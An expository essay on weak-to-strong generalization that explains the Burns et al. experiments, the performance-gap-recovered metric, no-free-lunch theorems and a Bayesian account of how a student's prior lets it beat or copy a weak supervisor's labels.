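# Inductive bias as the source of a student's gains over a weak supervisor

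## What does it mean for a student to exceed a weak supervisor?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a machine learning model learns a task from a supervisor's answers and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. This weak supervisor, or teacher, can be a person or a smaller model. It answers a set of training questions, getting some wrong, and its answers are called weak labels. The learning model, called the student, is then trained to match those labels without being told which are wrong. Researchers score the student on new questions against the true answers, which it never saw.

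Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely by having people rate the models' outputs, which only works if people can tell good outputs from bad. Once a model writes a million lines of intricate code, its human raters will miss things, and so they become weak supervisors. To study that situation ahead of time, the team used a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the future system.

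### The three-step experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned three models. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on one particular task.)

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels. This was the weak supervisor, and its predictions on questions outside its own training set became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the weak labels alone. This was the student.
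3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same large model on true labels. This gave a ceiling: what the large model can do on the task when the labels contain no mistakes.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text before the experiment began. That training took roughly ten million times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest. In the paper, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family with about the ability of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and not GPT-2 itself.

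The paper measures success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with true labels scores 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

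On yes-or-no questions, a student exceeds its supervisor when it corrects more of the supervisor's answers than it gets wrong by disagreeing. Each time the student disagrees with a wrong answer, it gains a point relative to the supervisor, and each time it disagrees with a right answer, it loses one. For example, if the supervisor answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, and the student corrects 20 of the 40 errors but changes 5 of the 60 right answers to wrong ones, the student scores 75.

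PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling the student closes, so a student with a higher PGR can be less accurate. In a side experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two more modern vision models. One student reached 60.7% and the other 64.2%. The less accurate student had the higher PGR (58% against 42%) because its ceiling was 63.7%, while the other's was 74.9%.

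### What the experiment found

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets covering areas such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and science. The team turned them into yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. Even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, the PGR stayed above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. It rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student.

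Results were weaker on chess puzzles, where the model received the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to produce the best next move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks.

Results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to the team's practical concern. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

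The team also tried changing what the student trains on. They blended each weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no, so that the student was penalized less for confidently contradicting its supervisor. For the largest students, the blend rose to three parts student and one part supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks. The method did rely on one true fact, that half of the answers are yes. Still, training mostly on the student's own answers worked far better than training on the supervisor's labels alone, which is an early hint that much of the answer came from the student.

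Later work has confirmed the effect on openly available models, though its size varies a lot and it sometimes reverses. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, a model sixteen times its size, and saw a gain on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a rise from 64.7% to 77.9% on science questions, but only from 64.9% to 65.9% on a reading task, when GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor trained on clean photographs labeled corrupted ones, and the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), two members of the team spent a week tuning four published methods on a chat-preference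 task and reached a PGR of only 0.23. AI agents that the team set to work on the same problem reached 0.97, but one of the agents' best methods gave no clear gain when the team tried it on a production model.

### Why the result is surprising

Nothing in the student's training favours exceeding the supervisor. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the student's answers are from the supervisor's labels. Departing from a weak label raises the loss whether the label is right or wrong. A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the errors, and score a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues say they would expect this outcome from plain fine-tuning with unlimited data.

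The students must have copied some of their supervisors' errors, because they agreed with the supervisors on test questions more often than the supervisors were right. In the reward-modelling runs with a large gap between the two models, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. But larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, despite having more capacity to reproduce them.

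One variant of the experiment shows that the student's gains depend heavily on the supervisor's labels being hard to copy. The team added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's label for it, so that a student could match the weak labels by reading them off. Average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

The team suggests, informally, that a large pretrained model already represents the task, so the labels do not have to teach it anything new. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some knowledge of whether that code does what the user asked. OpenAI calls this knowledge "latent", and the supervisor's job is to elicit it, or get the model to use it. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, describes the aim in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* as drawing out the strong model's capabilities as if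 one could train it on the truth. He adds that using the technique where nobody can check the answers is to some extent a "leap of faith on generalization".

Burns and colleagues use the word salience for how readily a pretrained model picks up a concept. The true task may be salient to the student while the supervisor's particular mistakes are not. EleutherAI restates this idea in Bayesian terms as a higher prior on the truth. The idea is plausible but doesn't yet explain much. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions, and the account is circular if the only sign that a concept is salient is that the student learned it.

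### Terms

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The *target concept* is the true function from inputs to answers that the trainer wants the student to learn. Here, it labels a review "favourable" exactly when the reviewer liked the film.

A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of functions it can output. For a program that fits straight lines to data, the hypothesis class is the set of all straight lines, so the program will never output a curve, whatever points it receives.

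Usually many functions in the class fit the data equally well. For example, the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on both the line $y = 2x$ and the curve $y = 2x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. At $x = 4$ the line gives 8 and the curve gives 14, and the three points don't determine which is right. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the data equally well. It can come from the model's design, a penalty on complicated functions, or stopping training early.

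A *prior* is inductive bias written as a probability distribution over concepts before the learner sees the weak labels. A learner might start with a probability of 0.9 on the line and 0.1 on the curve. Since both fit the three points perfectly, the odds stay at nine to one, and the learner's prediction at $x = 4$ depends almost entirely on its prior.

*Pretraining* is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, typically by predicting text, before it is given a particular task. It also leaves the model with an inductive bias. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews came to represent sentiment internally. When such a model is then trained on labelled film reviews, it will probably learn to detect whether the writer was pleased sooner than it learns an accidental property such as the number of commas.

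Labels can contain two kinds of error. A *random error* is independent from one input to the next. If the supervisor's finger slips on one review in ten, nothing about a review helps predict whether the supervisor will mislabel it. A *systematic error* follows a pattern that the student could learn. For example, a supervisor who misses sarcasm will repeatedly mark mocking reviews as favourable.

When a supervisor's errors are systematic, the student could learn to predict "what the supervisor would say" instead of learning the target concept. This alternative is called the *imitation hypothesis*. It fits the weak labels at least as well as the truth does, and better wherever the supervisor erred, because the labels are the supervisor's own answers.

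Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error using a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. In one condition, the supervisor had access to only some of the student's features, so the student could in principle reproduce all of its mistakes. The student hardly improved on this supervisor. In the other condition, they randomly flipped some of the true labels until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as the first supervisor's. The student was then much more accurate than its labels. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not by itself determine whether a student will exceed it.

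### Two versions of the claim

The imitation hypothesis always fits the weak labels at least as well as the truth does, so a better fit cannot explain why a student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor. The natural candidate is the student's prior, but people can mean two different things by this explanation.

The strong version of the claim is that whenever a student beats its supervisor, the whole gain comes from an inductive bias that already favoured the target concept. A single gain from another source would refute this. The random flips above are an obvious place to look for one, because there the student seems to benefit only from averaging over many labels.

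The modest version is that nobody can prove in advance that a student will improve on its supervisor without assuming something about the student's prior. The labels may still contribute to the gain, and a student with a poor prior may still improve by luck on a particular task. But no theorem can guarantee a gain for every target concept and every prior. The strong version implies the modest one, but a counterexample to the strong version might not refute the modest one.

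## Why can weak labels alone not make a student better than its supervisor?

Even labels with no mistakes determine only the answers to the questions they belong to. A student's answers to new questions also depend on its inductive bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems state this precisely. The student is in a worse position when some of the labels are wrong.

### The theorem for correct labels

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for which kinds are tasty. After a learner has tried six kinds, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one rule,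 one right under two rules, and neither right under the remaining rule, for an average of half right. This holds whether the learner expects untried bowls to resemble the ones it has tried or to differ from them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and the learner sees the true answers for $m < n$ of the inputs.

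1. A function assigns one of $k$ answers to each of the $n$ inputs, so there are $k^n$ functions.
2. The data fix a function's answers at $m$ inputs and leave the other $n-m$ free. So $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data.
3. Pick any unseen input $x'$ and any answer $y'$. The functions that fit the data and also give $y'$ at $x'$ have $m+1$ fixed answers. There are $k^{n-m-1}$ of them, and this number is the same for every choice of $y'$.

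A uniform prior gives every function the same probability. When the data arrive, the learner discards the functions that don't fit, and the rest remain equally probable. The probability that the answer at $x'$ is $y'$ is then

$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}} = \frac{1}{k},$$

which is what it was before the learner saw anything. On yes-or-no questions it is one half, and a million correct labels leave it at one half.

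The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it applies to large neural networks as well as simple rules. All $k^{n-m}$ functions produce the same training data, so a learner that has only that data will give the same output for each of them.

Restricting the learner to a small hypothesis class leaves less room for fitting accidents in the data, but choosing which small class to use already takes an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with an example. The inputs and answers are the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. As with the line and the curve earlier, two functions fit all three points: a straight line, which sends 0 to 0, and a cubic, which sends 0 to 9. The class of straight lines has 361 members. The cubic belongs to the class of functions that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$, followed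 by any linear part, which also has 361 members. A preference for small classes therefore gives no reason to choose the straight lines over the cubics.

David Wolpert worked out the first of these theorems in the early 1990s, and a 1994 paper by Schaffer made them widely known as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert counted errors only on inputs outside the training set, so a learner gets no credit for repeating answers it has seen. Researchers score weak-to-strong students the same way.

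### A version without the uniform prior

A theorem in the 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David applies to any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a yes-or-no task on which its expected error over all inputs, seen and unseen, is at least one quarter, even though another learner would make no errors on that task. The theorem does not assume that all functions are equally likely.

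The error bound of a quarter follows from the counting argument. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and the learner errs on half of those when averaged over all functions, so its average error is at least a quarter. At least one function must therefore give an error that large. A learner that always outputs that function, whatever the data, makes no errors on this task. The proof uses the uniform distribution only to show that a bad task exists.

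Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of this kind "absolute" because they don't depend on assumptions about how likely each task is. He proves several such results for learners that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. In the simplest case, any method gets every digit right from some point on for only countably many sequences, and fails to do so for uncountably many others.

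Learning theory also has positive guarantees. They don't conflict with the negative results because they hold relative to a hypothesis class, as Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. There must be a limit on how many inputs the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Given enough examples, the learner will then very probably find a function whose error is close to the lowest in the class. That lowest error is small only if the class contains a function close to the truth, and the theory doesn't help with choosing such a class in advance. Sterkenburg makes the same point by quoting the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that "data alone is not enough".

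With weak labels, these guarantees also concern the wrong target. In the standard set-up described in *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), the training and test examples come from one distribution, which includes any mislabelling. If people sometimes mark good emails as spam, the test emails will contain the same kind of mistake, and the classifier's score measures how well it predicts the marks. If weak labels replace those marks, the theory guarantees that the student will predict the *supervisor's answers* nearly as well as any function in its class could. The best predictor of those answers is the truth if the errors are random and each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but it is the imitation hypothesis if the errors are systematic.

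### Gains come from disagreements

A student beats its supervisor on yes-or-no questions when it corrects more answers than it spoils, and an elementary calculation turns this into a formula. Let $d$ be the share of inputs on which the student and the supervisor disagree, and let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy on those inputs. Only these inputs affect the difference in accuracy, and on each of them exactly one of the two is right. The supervisor therefore earns $da$ on the disputed inputs and the student earns $d(1-a)$, so

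$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = d(1-a) - da = d(1-2a).$$

Suppose they disagree on 10% of inputs and the supervisor is wrong on 70% of these. Then $d = 0.1$ and $a = 0.3$, and the gain is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, or 4 points. Out of every hundred answers, the student has corrected seven and spoiled three. (With more than two possible answers, as in the chess puzzles, both can be wrong in different ways, and $d(1-2a)$ is only an upper limit on the gain.)

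A student outperforms its supervisor only if the supervisor is right less than half the time on the inputs where they disagree. This is hard when the supervisor is right more than half the time overall, because the student has to find the inputs where the supervisor is usually wrong. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on a random 10% of inputs loses 2 percentage points of accuracy if the supervisor is 60% accurate, and 8 if the supervisor is 90% accurate.

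Researchers can measure $d$ without knowing the true answers, by comparing the two sets of predictions. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors less as the gap in size between them grew. But for a given $d$, the gain can be anywhere from $-d$ to $d$, depending on $a$, which researchers can't measure without the true answers.

The weak labels do not determine $a$ either. In the example above, suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student 64%. Imagine a second world in which the supervisor gives all the same answers, but the true answer to every disputed question is reversed. The weak labels are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same student. But in the second world the supervisor is right on 70% of the disputed inputs, so it scores 64% and the student scores 60%. For any student that beats its supervisor on one target concept, there is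 another target concept, with identical weak labels, on which it loses by the same margin. This argument is absolute in Belot's sense, since it makes no assumption about how probable either world is.

Knowing the supervisor's overall accuracy wouldn't help. Someone sure that the supervisor is 60% accurate could rule out the second world, where its accuracy is 64%, but not a third world where the student is still worse than the supervisor. The third world is the same as the second, except that the student and supervisor are also wrong on another 4% of inputs, where they give the same answer. This lowers the supervisor's accuracy to 60% and the student's to 56%.

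*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for a supervisor who rewards a model's replies but lacks the resources to check them. If a fabricated reply looks the same to the supervisor in two possible worlds, the supervisor rewards it equally in both. The model then receives identical updates, so it cannot learn from training which world it is in.

### The best student under a uniform prior

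The two worlds need not be equally probable. If the supervisor is usually right, a world in which it is right on most of the disputed inputs is more probable than one in which it is wrong on most of them. Without a prior that favours some concepts over others, the student is therefore probably wrong when it disagrees with the supervisor.

Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no questions, with a uniform prior over all $2^n$ functions that could answer them. The supervisor labels $m$ of the questions, and each label is correct with probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the others. The student's goal is to maximize its expected accuracy.

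The derivation is again elementary. A uniform prior over all functions amounts to a separate fair coin flip for the true answer to each question. The labels on other questions concern other coins, so they have no bearing on this one. If the supervisor labels a question "yes", Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives

$$P(\text{truth is yes} \mid \text{label is yes}) = \frac{\tfrac12 p}{\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 (1-p)} = p.$$

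Since $p$ is above one half, the student's best answer to a labeled question is the supervisor's label, whether that label is "yes" or "no". On questions without a label, the probability of each answer stays at one half, so the student can only guess.

For example, suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and labels 500 of 1,000 questions. On average, the student gets 350 of the labelled questions and 250 of the others right, or 60% overall, while the supervisor would get 70% of the 1,000 right. On new questions alone, the student scores 50%. A student trained on true labels would also score 50% on new questions, so in this setting there is no performance gap to recover.

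Under a uniform prior, the supervisor's random errors harm the student as much as the supervisor's accuracy implies. Averaging them out requires several labels that bear on the same question, and here each label bears on only one. This is true even though one would expect random errors to be the easiest kind to overcome, and they did students little harm when Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random.

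In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) write that a successful student corrects its teacher's errors ("pseudolabel correction") and does well on inputs the teacher did not label ("coverage expansion"). A student with a uniform prior can do neither. They argue that the student succeeds because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. This limitation depends on which functions the student can express and how the data are distributed, and a student that could express every function equally well would not have it.

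### How much information do the labels carry?

People sometimes use information theory to make a shorter argument for the same conclusion. The mutual information between two quantities measures, in bits, how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds.

In weak-to-strong training the truth influences the supervisor, the supervisor produces the labels, and the labels shape the student. If each stage depends on the truth only through the stage before it, then the *data-processing inequality* applies:

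$$I(\text{truth}; \text{student}) \le I(\text{truth}; \text{labels}) \le I(\text{truth}; \text{supervisor}).$$

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so a student trained only on weak labels cannot contain more information about the truth than those labels do.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the inequality to models that learn from model-generated data, and calls a training procedure "information-closed" if it has no other source of information about the truth. A fixed reference or an outside check on the answers opens a closed procedure, but random choices during training don't, because randomness unconnected to the truth adds no information about it. A pretrained student isn't closed either, because people who knew a great deal about the world wrote the text it learned from. That text gives the student information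 about the truth that doesn't come from the supervisor.

Even in a closed procedure, the student can be more accurate than the supervisor, because the inequality limits information rather than accuracy. A supervisor that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has an accuracy of zero, but its labels carry complete information about the correct answers, so a student built to reverse them would score 100%.

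Many labels can also jointly settle what each one leaves in doubt. A label that is right 60% of the time, on a question with even odds, carries about 0.029 bits, so a thousand such labels with independent errors can carry about 29 bits. Under a uniform prior, the truth about those thousand questions amounts to 1,000 bits, so nearly all of it remains unknown. But if the student starts out certain that the target concept is one of two functions that give opposite answers to every question, it needs only one bit. The true function will match around 600 of the labels and the false one around 400, and the chance that the false one matches more is negligible. The student therefore picks the true function and answers every question correctly, including new ones, even though its supervisor is wrong 40% of the time.

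This example is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information the labels can contribute. The student's prior had already determined everything except one bit, so the labels had to supply only that bit, and they did.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that review their own work, noting that the inequality bounds "the *information channel*, not achievable quality directly". *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) gives another example, from classification. In theory, simplifying the input first can never help an ideal classifier. The paper constructs a simplifying step that helps a practical classifier trained on limited data, even one that would approach the ideal with unlimited data. The step adds no information, but it lets the classifier make better use of the information already in the input.

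*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes a possible source of such a benefit. A generator learns from a set of real measurements and then produces artificial ones to add to the set. The artificial data contain no information about the system beyond what was in the real data, but adding them can still improve estimates. The paper attributes the improvement to the generator's bias, which steadies the estimates by pulling them in a particular direction. Drawing more samples reduces the random part of the error until only the generator's own error remains. If the bias pulled in the wrong direction, more samples would not correct it.

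### Is the uniform prior realistic?

The main objection to the original theorems is that nobody should believe in a uniform prior over functions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that someone with this prior would have to consider a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. A uniform prior is a very strong opinion, though it may look like the absence of one, because it implies that observed cases have no connection with unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues that describes it as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It isn't surprising that all learners do equally badly in such a universe.

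I think this would be a decisive objection if the argument needed the uniform prior to be true.

It doesn't. Neither the textbook theorem nor the two-world argument uses it, and the copying result uses it only to show what happens to a student with no useful preference among concepts.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, likewise denies ever recommending a uniform prior. He uses it to work out what a learner's success depends on. In his formula, expected performance depends on how well the learner's way of turning data into guesses aligns with the actual probabilities of the target functions given the data. A learner does well to the extent that it favours the functions that tend to be true. Showing that the real distribution isn't uniform is therefore not enough to justify a particular learner, because a non-uniform distribution could favour a different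 one.

Wolpert holds that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must either show that the true distribution suits it or give up any claim to a formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has never justified treating all learning situations as equally probable, and that users don't have to give such a proof. They still accept the weaker claim that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other algorithm would. That seems right, and it is enough to support the modest version of the claim about weak supervision.

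Anyone who rejects the uniform prior also concedes that a prior is needed, because they hold that some functions are more probable than others before the labels arrive. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the specific theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions about the functions, but argues that their "structural lesson" survives. Those assumptions still have to come from somewhere other than the data at hand. A common suggestion is that real-world targets tend to be simple. If so, there is reason to expect a prior that favors simple functions to do well.

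Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot get its prior from earlier tasks alone, because the counting argument also applies to sequences of tasks. If every possible function is numbered, a sequence of tasks can be treated as a single larger task in which the learner predicts the number of the next function. By the same proof, the earlier functions leave every possibility for the next one equally open, unless the learner already has some bias about how tasks resemble each other. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

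Learning from experience can still work, since no actual learner starts from a uniform prior. But a student's prior can be wrong. In the earlier example, a student whose prior favoured the true concept gained 4 points over its supervisor. In the second world, the same student with the same labels loses 4 points because of that prior.

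## How does a prior turn weak labels into better answers?

Bayes' rule describes exactly how a prior and a set of labels combine. Suppose a student starts with a list of concepts, each of which answers every possible question, and gives each concept $c$ a prior probability $P(c)$. The supervisor then provides labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The student's new probability for each concept, called the posterior, is

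$$P(c \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; P(c) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c, x_i).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the student rescales the results to add up to one. The factor $P(y_i \mid c, x_i)$ is the probability that the supervisor would give the label $y_i$ if $c$ were the true concept. To calculate it, the student needs an *error model*, an assumption about how often and where the supervisor goes wrong. For a supervisor with 80% accuracy, the simplest error model assigns probability 0.8 to a label that matches $c$'s answer and 0.2 to one that doesn't.

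Training adjusts a language model's weights in small steps rather than carrying out this calculation, so the result need not match a Bayesian posterior. The formula is still useful because it separates what the labels contribute from what the student had before training on them.

### The error model is part of the prior

Suppose the supervisor that misses sarcasm labels 100 film reviews, 20 of which are sarcastic attacks written in cheerful words. It marks those 20 as favourable and gets the other 80 right. The true concept, "the reviewer liked the film", matches 80 of the labels, while a rival concept, "the review uses cheerful words", matches all 100.

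If the student assumes random errors at a rate of 20%, each mismatch with a label makes a concept four times less probable relative to one that matches. The 20 disputed labels then favour the rival by a factor of $4^{20}$, or about a trillion. If the student instead assumes that the supervisor mislabels 90% of sarcastic reviews and 1% of the others, each disputed label has probability 0.9 under the true concept, where it is a mistake, and 0.1 under the rival, where it is correct. The same labels now favour the true concept by a factor of $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$.

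The student can't tell from the labels which error model is right, because different truths can be consistent with the same labels, as in the two-world argument. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct such a pair of worlds for numerical answers. The student's mean squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other.

An error model, like the student's prior over concepts, is therefore an assumption that the student brings to the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes how to train a network to predict, from a model's internal activations, which weak labels to trust. In Bayesian terms, this is an error model that varies with the input. It requires information about where the supervisor errs that the weak labels alone can't provide.

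### When does a student start copying its supervisor?

The imitation hypothesis competes with the truth in the same way as the cheerful-words concept. We can measure this competition in bits. A label to which a hypothesis gave probability $p$ counts $-\log_2 p$ bits against that hypothesis, and each bit halves its probability relative to a hypothesis that gave the label probability 1.

Take a supervisor with 80% accuracy whose errors follow a pattern. The truth, combined with an error model of 20% random noise, pays 0.32 bits for each correct label and 2.32 bits for each wrong one. On average it pays

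$$0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits per label}.$$

The imitation hypothesis predicts every label with certainty, so the labels never lower its likelihood. The truth loses about 0.72 bits per label relative to it, and can stay ahead only if the prior favors it. Suppose the prior makes the truth $2^{1000}$ times as probable as the imitation hypothesis, an advantage of 1,000 bits. After $n$ labels, the remaining advantage is about $1000 - 0.72n$ bits, which reaches zero after about 1,385 labels.

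Suppose a prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If describing the supervisor's mistakes takes 1,000 bits, the truth has a 1,000-bit advantage. This is smaller than it sounds, because 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text.

With 1,000 labels, the truth is still about 278 bits ahead, and a student choosing between these two hypotheses would answer every new question correctly. With 2,000 labels, the imitation hypothesis is about 444 bits ahead, and the student is 80% accurate, like its supervisor, so the PGR falls from 1 to 0. The truth loses its lead sooner when the supervisor is less accurate, because each label reduces the lead by more bits. The lead is gone after about 1,030 labels if the supervisor is 60% accurate, and after about 3,490 if it is 95% accurate.

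All this applies to errors that a compact hypothesis can predict. If the errors are random, the imitation hypothesis has to list them. On average, under a prior of the kind just described, the list lowers the hypothesis's prior probability at least as much as it raises the probability the hypothesis assigns to the labels.

Real students are unlikely to switch this abruptly, because they can learn some of a supervisor's errors without learning the rest. Suppose 5% of reviews are sarcastic and the supervisor gets all of them wrong, which accounts for a quarter of its errors. A hypothesis that combines the truth with this one exception needs about 0.60 bits to encode each label, 0.12 fewer than the truth alone. If adding the exception lowers the hypothesis's log prior probability by 30 bits, the shorter encoding makes up the difference after about 240 labels. The student would then copy the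 simplest mistakes first, and its accuracy would fall in steps.

The student also needs enough labels to find the truth before this decline begins. Suppose an unrelated concept agrees with the truth on half of all inputs and starts 60 bits ahead of it. The supervisor's labels match the truth 80% of the time and the unrelated concept 50% of the time. Under the 20% noise model, each label moves the truth ahead by 0.6 bits on average, so the truth takes the lead after about 100 labels. In this example, the student favors the truth when it has between about 100 and 1,385 labels.

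### Do experiments show this pattern?

The overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modelling resembles the later part of this curve. To measure its effect, they compared students at the end of training with students stopped when their true accuracy was highest. This isn't a usable method, since it relies on the true answers. Stopping then raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Choosing the stopping point by the weak labels recovered only part of the gain on the language tasks, leaving the PGR about 10 points below the best.

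Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, prove that copying is the end point if nothing restrains the student. Let $R(A,B)$ measure how far apart the predictions of $A$ and $B$ are on average. They show that

$$\left| R(\text{student}, \text{truth}) - R(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) \right| = O\!\left(\sqrt{R(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})}\right).$$

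The left side is the student's gain or loss relative to the supervisor. The right side shrinks to zero as the student fits the supervisor more closely. With unlimited weak labels, a student able to fit them perfectly would do no better or worse than the supervisor.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows the small-data end of the curve in an experiment where a supervisor trained on 5,000 true labels taught a larger network. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted them all, but its accuracy on new inputs stayed near the supervisor's. With 2,000, it surpassed the supervisor. More weak labels can therefore help or hurt, depending on where the student is on the curve.

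The effect of a more capable student is harder to predict. If the student can describe its supervisor more easily, it gives the imitation hypothesis a higher prior. If the truth's advantage drops from 1,000 bits to 100, it lasts for only about 139 labels. This suggests that larger students should copy more, yet Burns and colleagues found that they copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Pretraining may have improved larger models more at the true task than at predicting small models' mistakes, so the truth's advantage grew with size. The trend could reverse with more training data or a larger gap between student and supervisor. Burns and colleagues trained on limited data for a small number of passes, and they note that networks often struggle to fit other networks' predictions even when they have the capacity.

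### Salience as a prior

EleutherAI's reading of salience as a higher prior on the truth rests on a comparison with *regularization*, which means adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage certain solutions. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows why a penalty acts as a prior:

$$-\log P(c \mid \text{labels}) = \underbrace{-\log P(\text{labels} \mid c)}_{\text{training loss}} \; \underbrace{-\log P(c)}_{\text{penalty}} \; + \; \text{constant}.$$

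The most probable concept is the one with the lowest sum of loss and penalty. A concept is salient if its penalty is small, so a student may learn it even when another concept fits the labels better.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalizing large coefficients. The penalty corresponds to a prior that expects coefficients near zero. The weighted form penalizes some coefficients more than others. Moniri and Hassani show that a student can outperform its teacher when its penalties suit the target better, for instance when they are smaller for the coefficients the target depends on.

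Calling salience a prior doesn't remove the circularity noted earlier. To use salience as an explanation, someone would have to estimate a concept's prior weight before training on the weak labels, perhaps by prompting the pretrained model. A high prior also doesn't guarantee truth. EleutherAI considers a student that repeatedly relabels its own training data. Such a student would probably drift towards whatever function was most salient to it, even if that function was unrelated to the task.

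### Can a larger student fail to contain its supervisor?

When a weak supervisor's labels come from a mixture of hypotheses, a strong student may not be able to imitate the supervisor exactly, even though a larger model can represent whatever a smaller one can.

A supervisor might be undecided between "every coin lands heads" and "every coin lands tails", with equal probability on each. Sampling labels from it one at a time gives a jumbled sequence such as heads, tails, tails, heads. The hypothesis "each coin is fair" describes this sequence, but a student could have both of the supervisor's hypotheses, and thousands more, without having that one. To be sure of imitating the supervisor, the student needs hypotheses that match mixtures of the supervisor's hypotheses, as well as the individual hypotheses.

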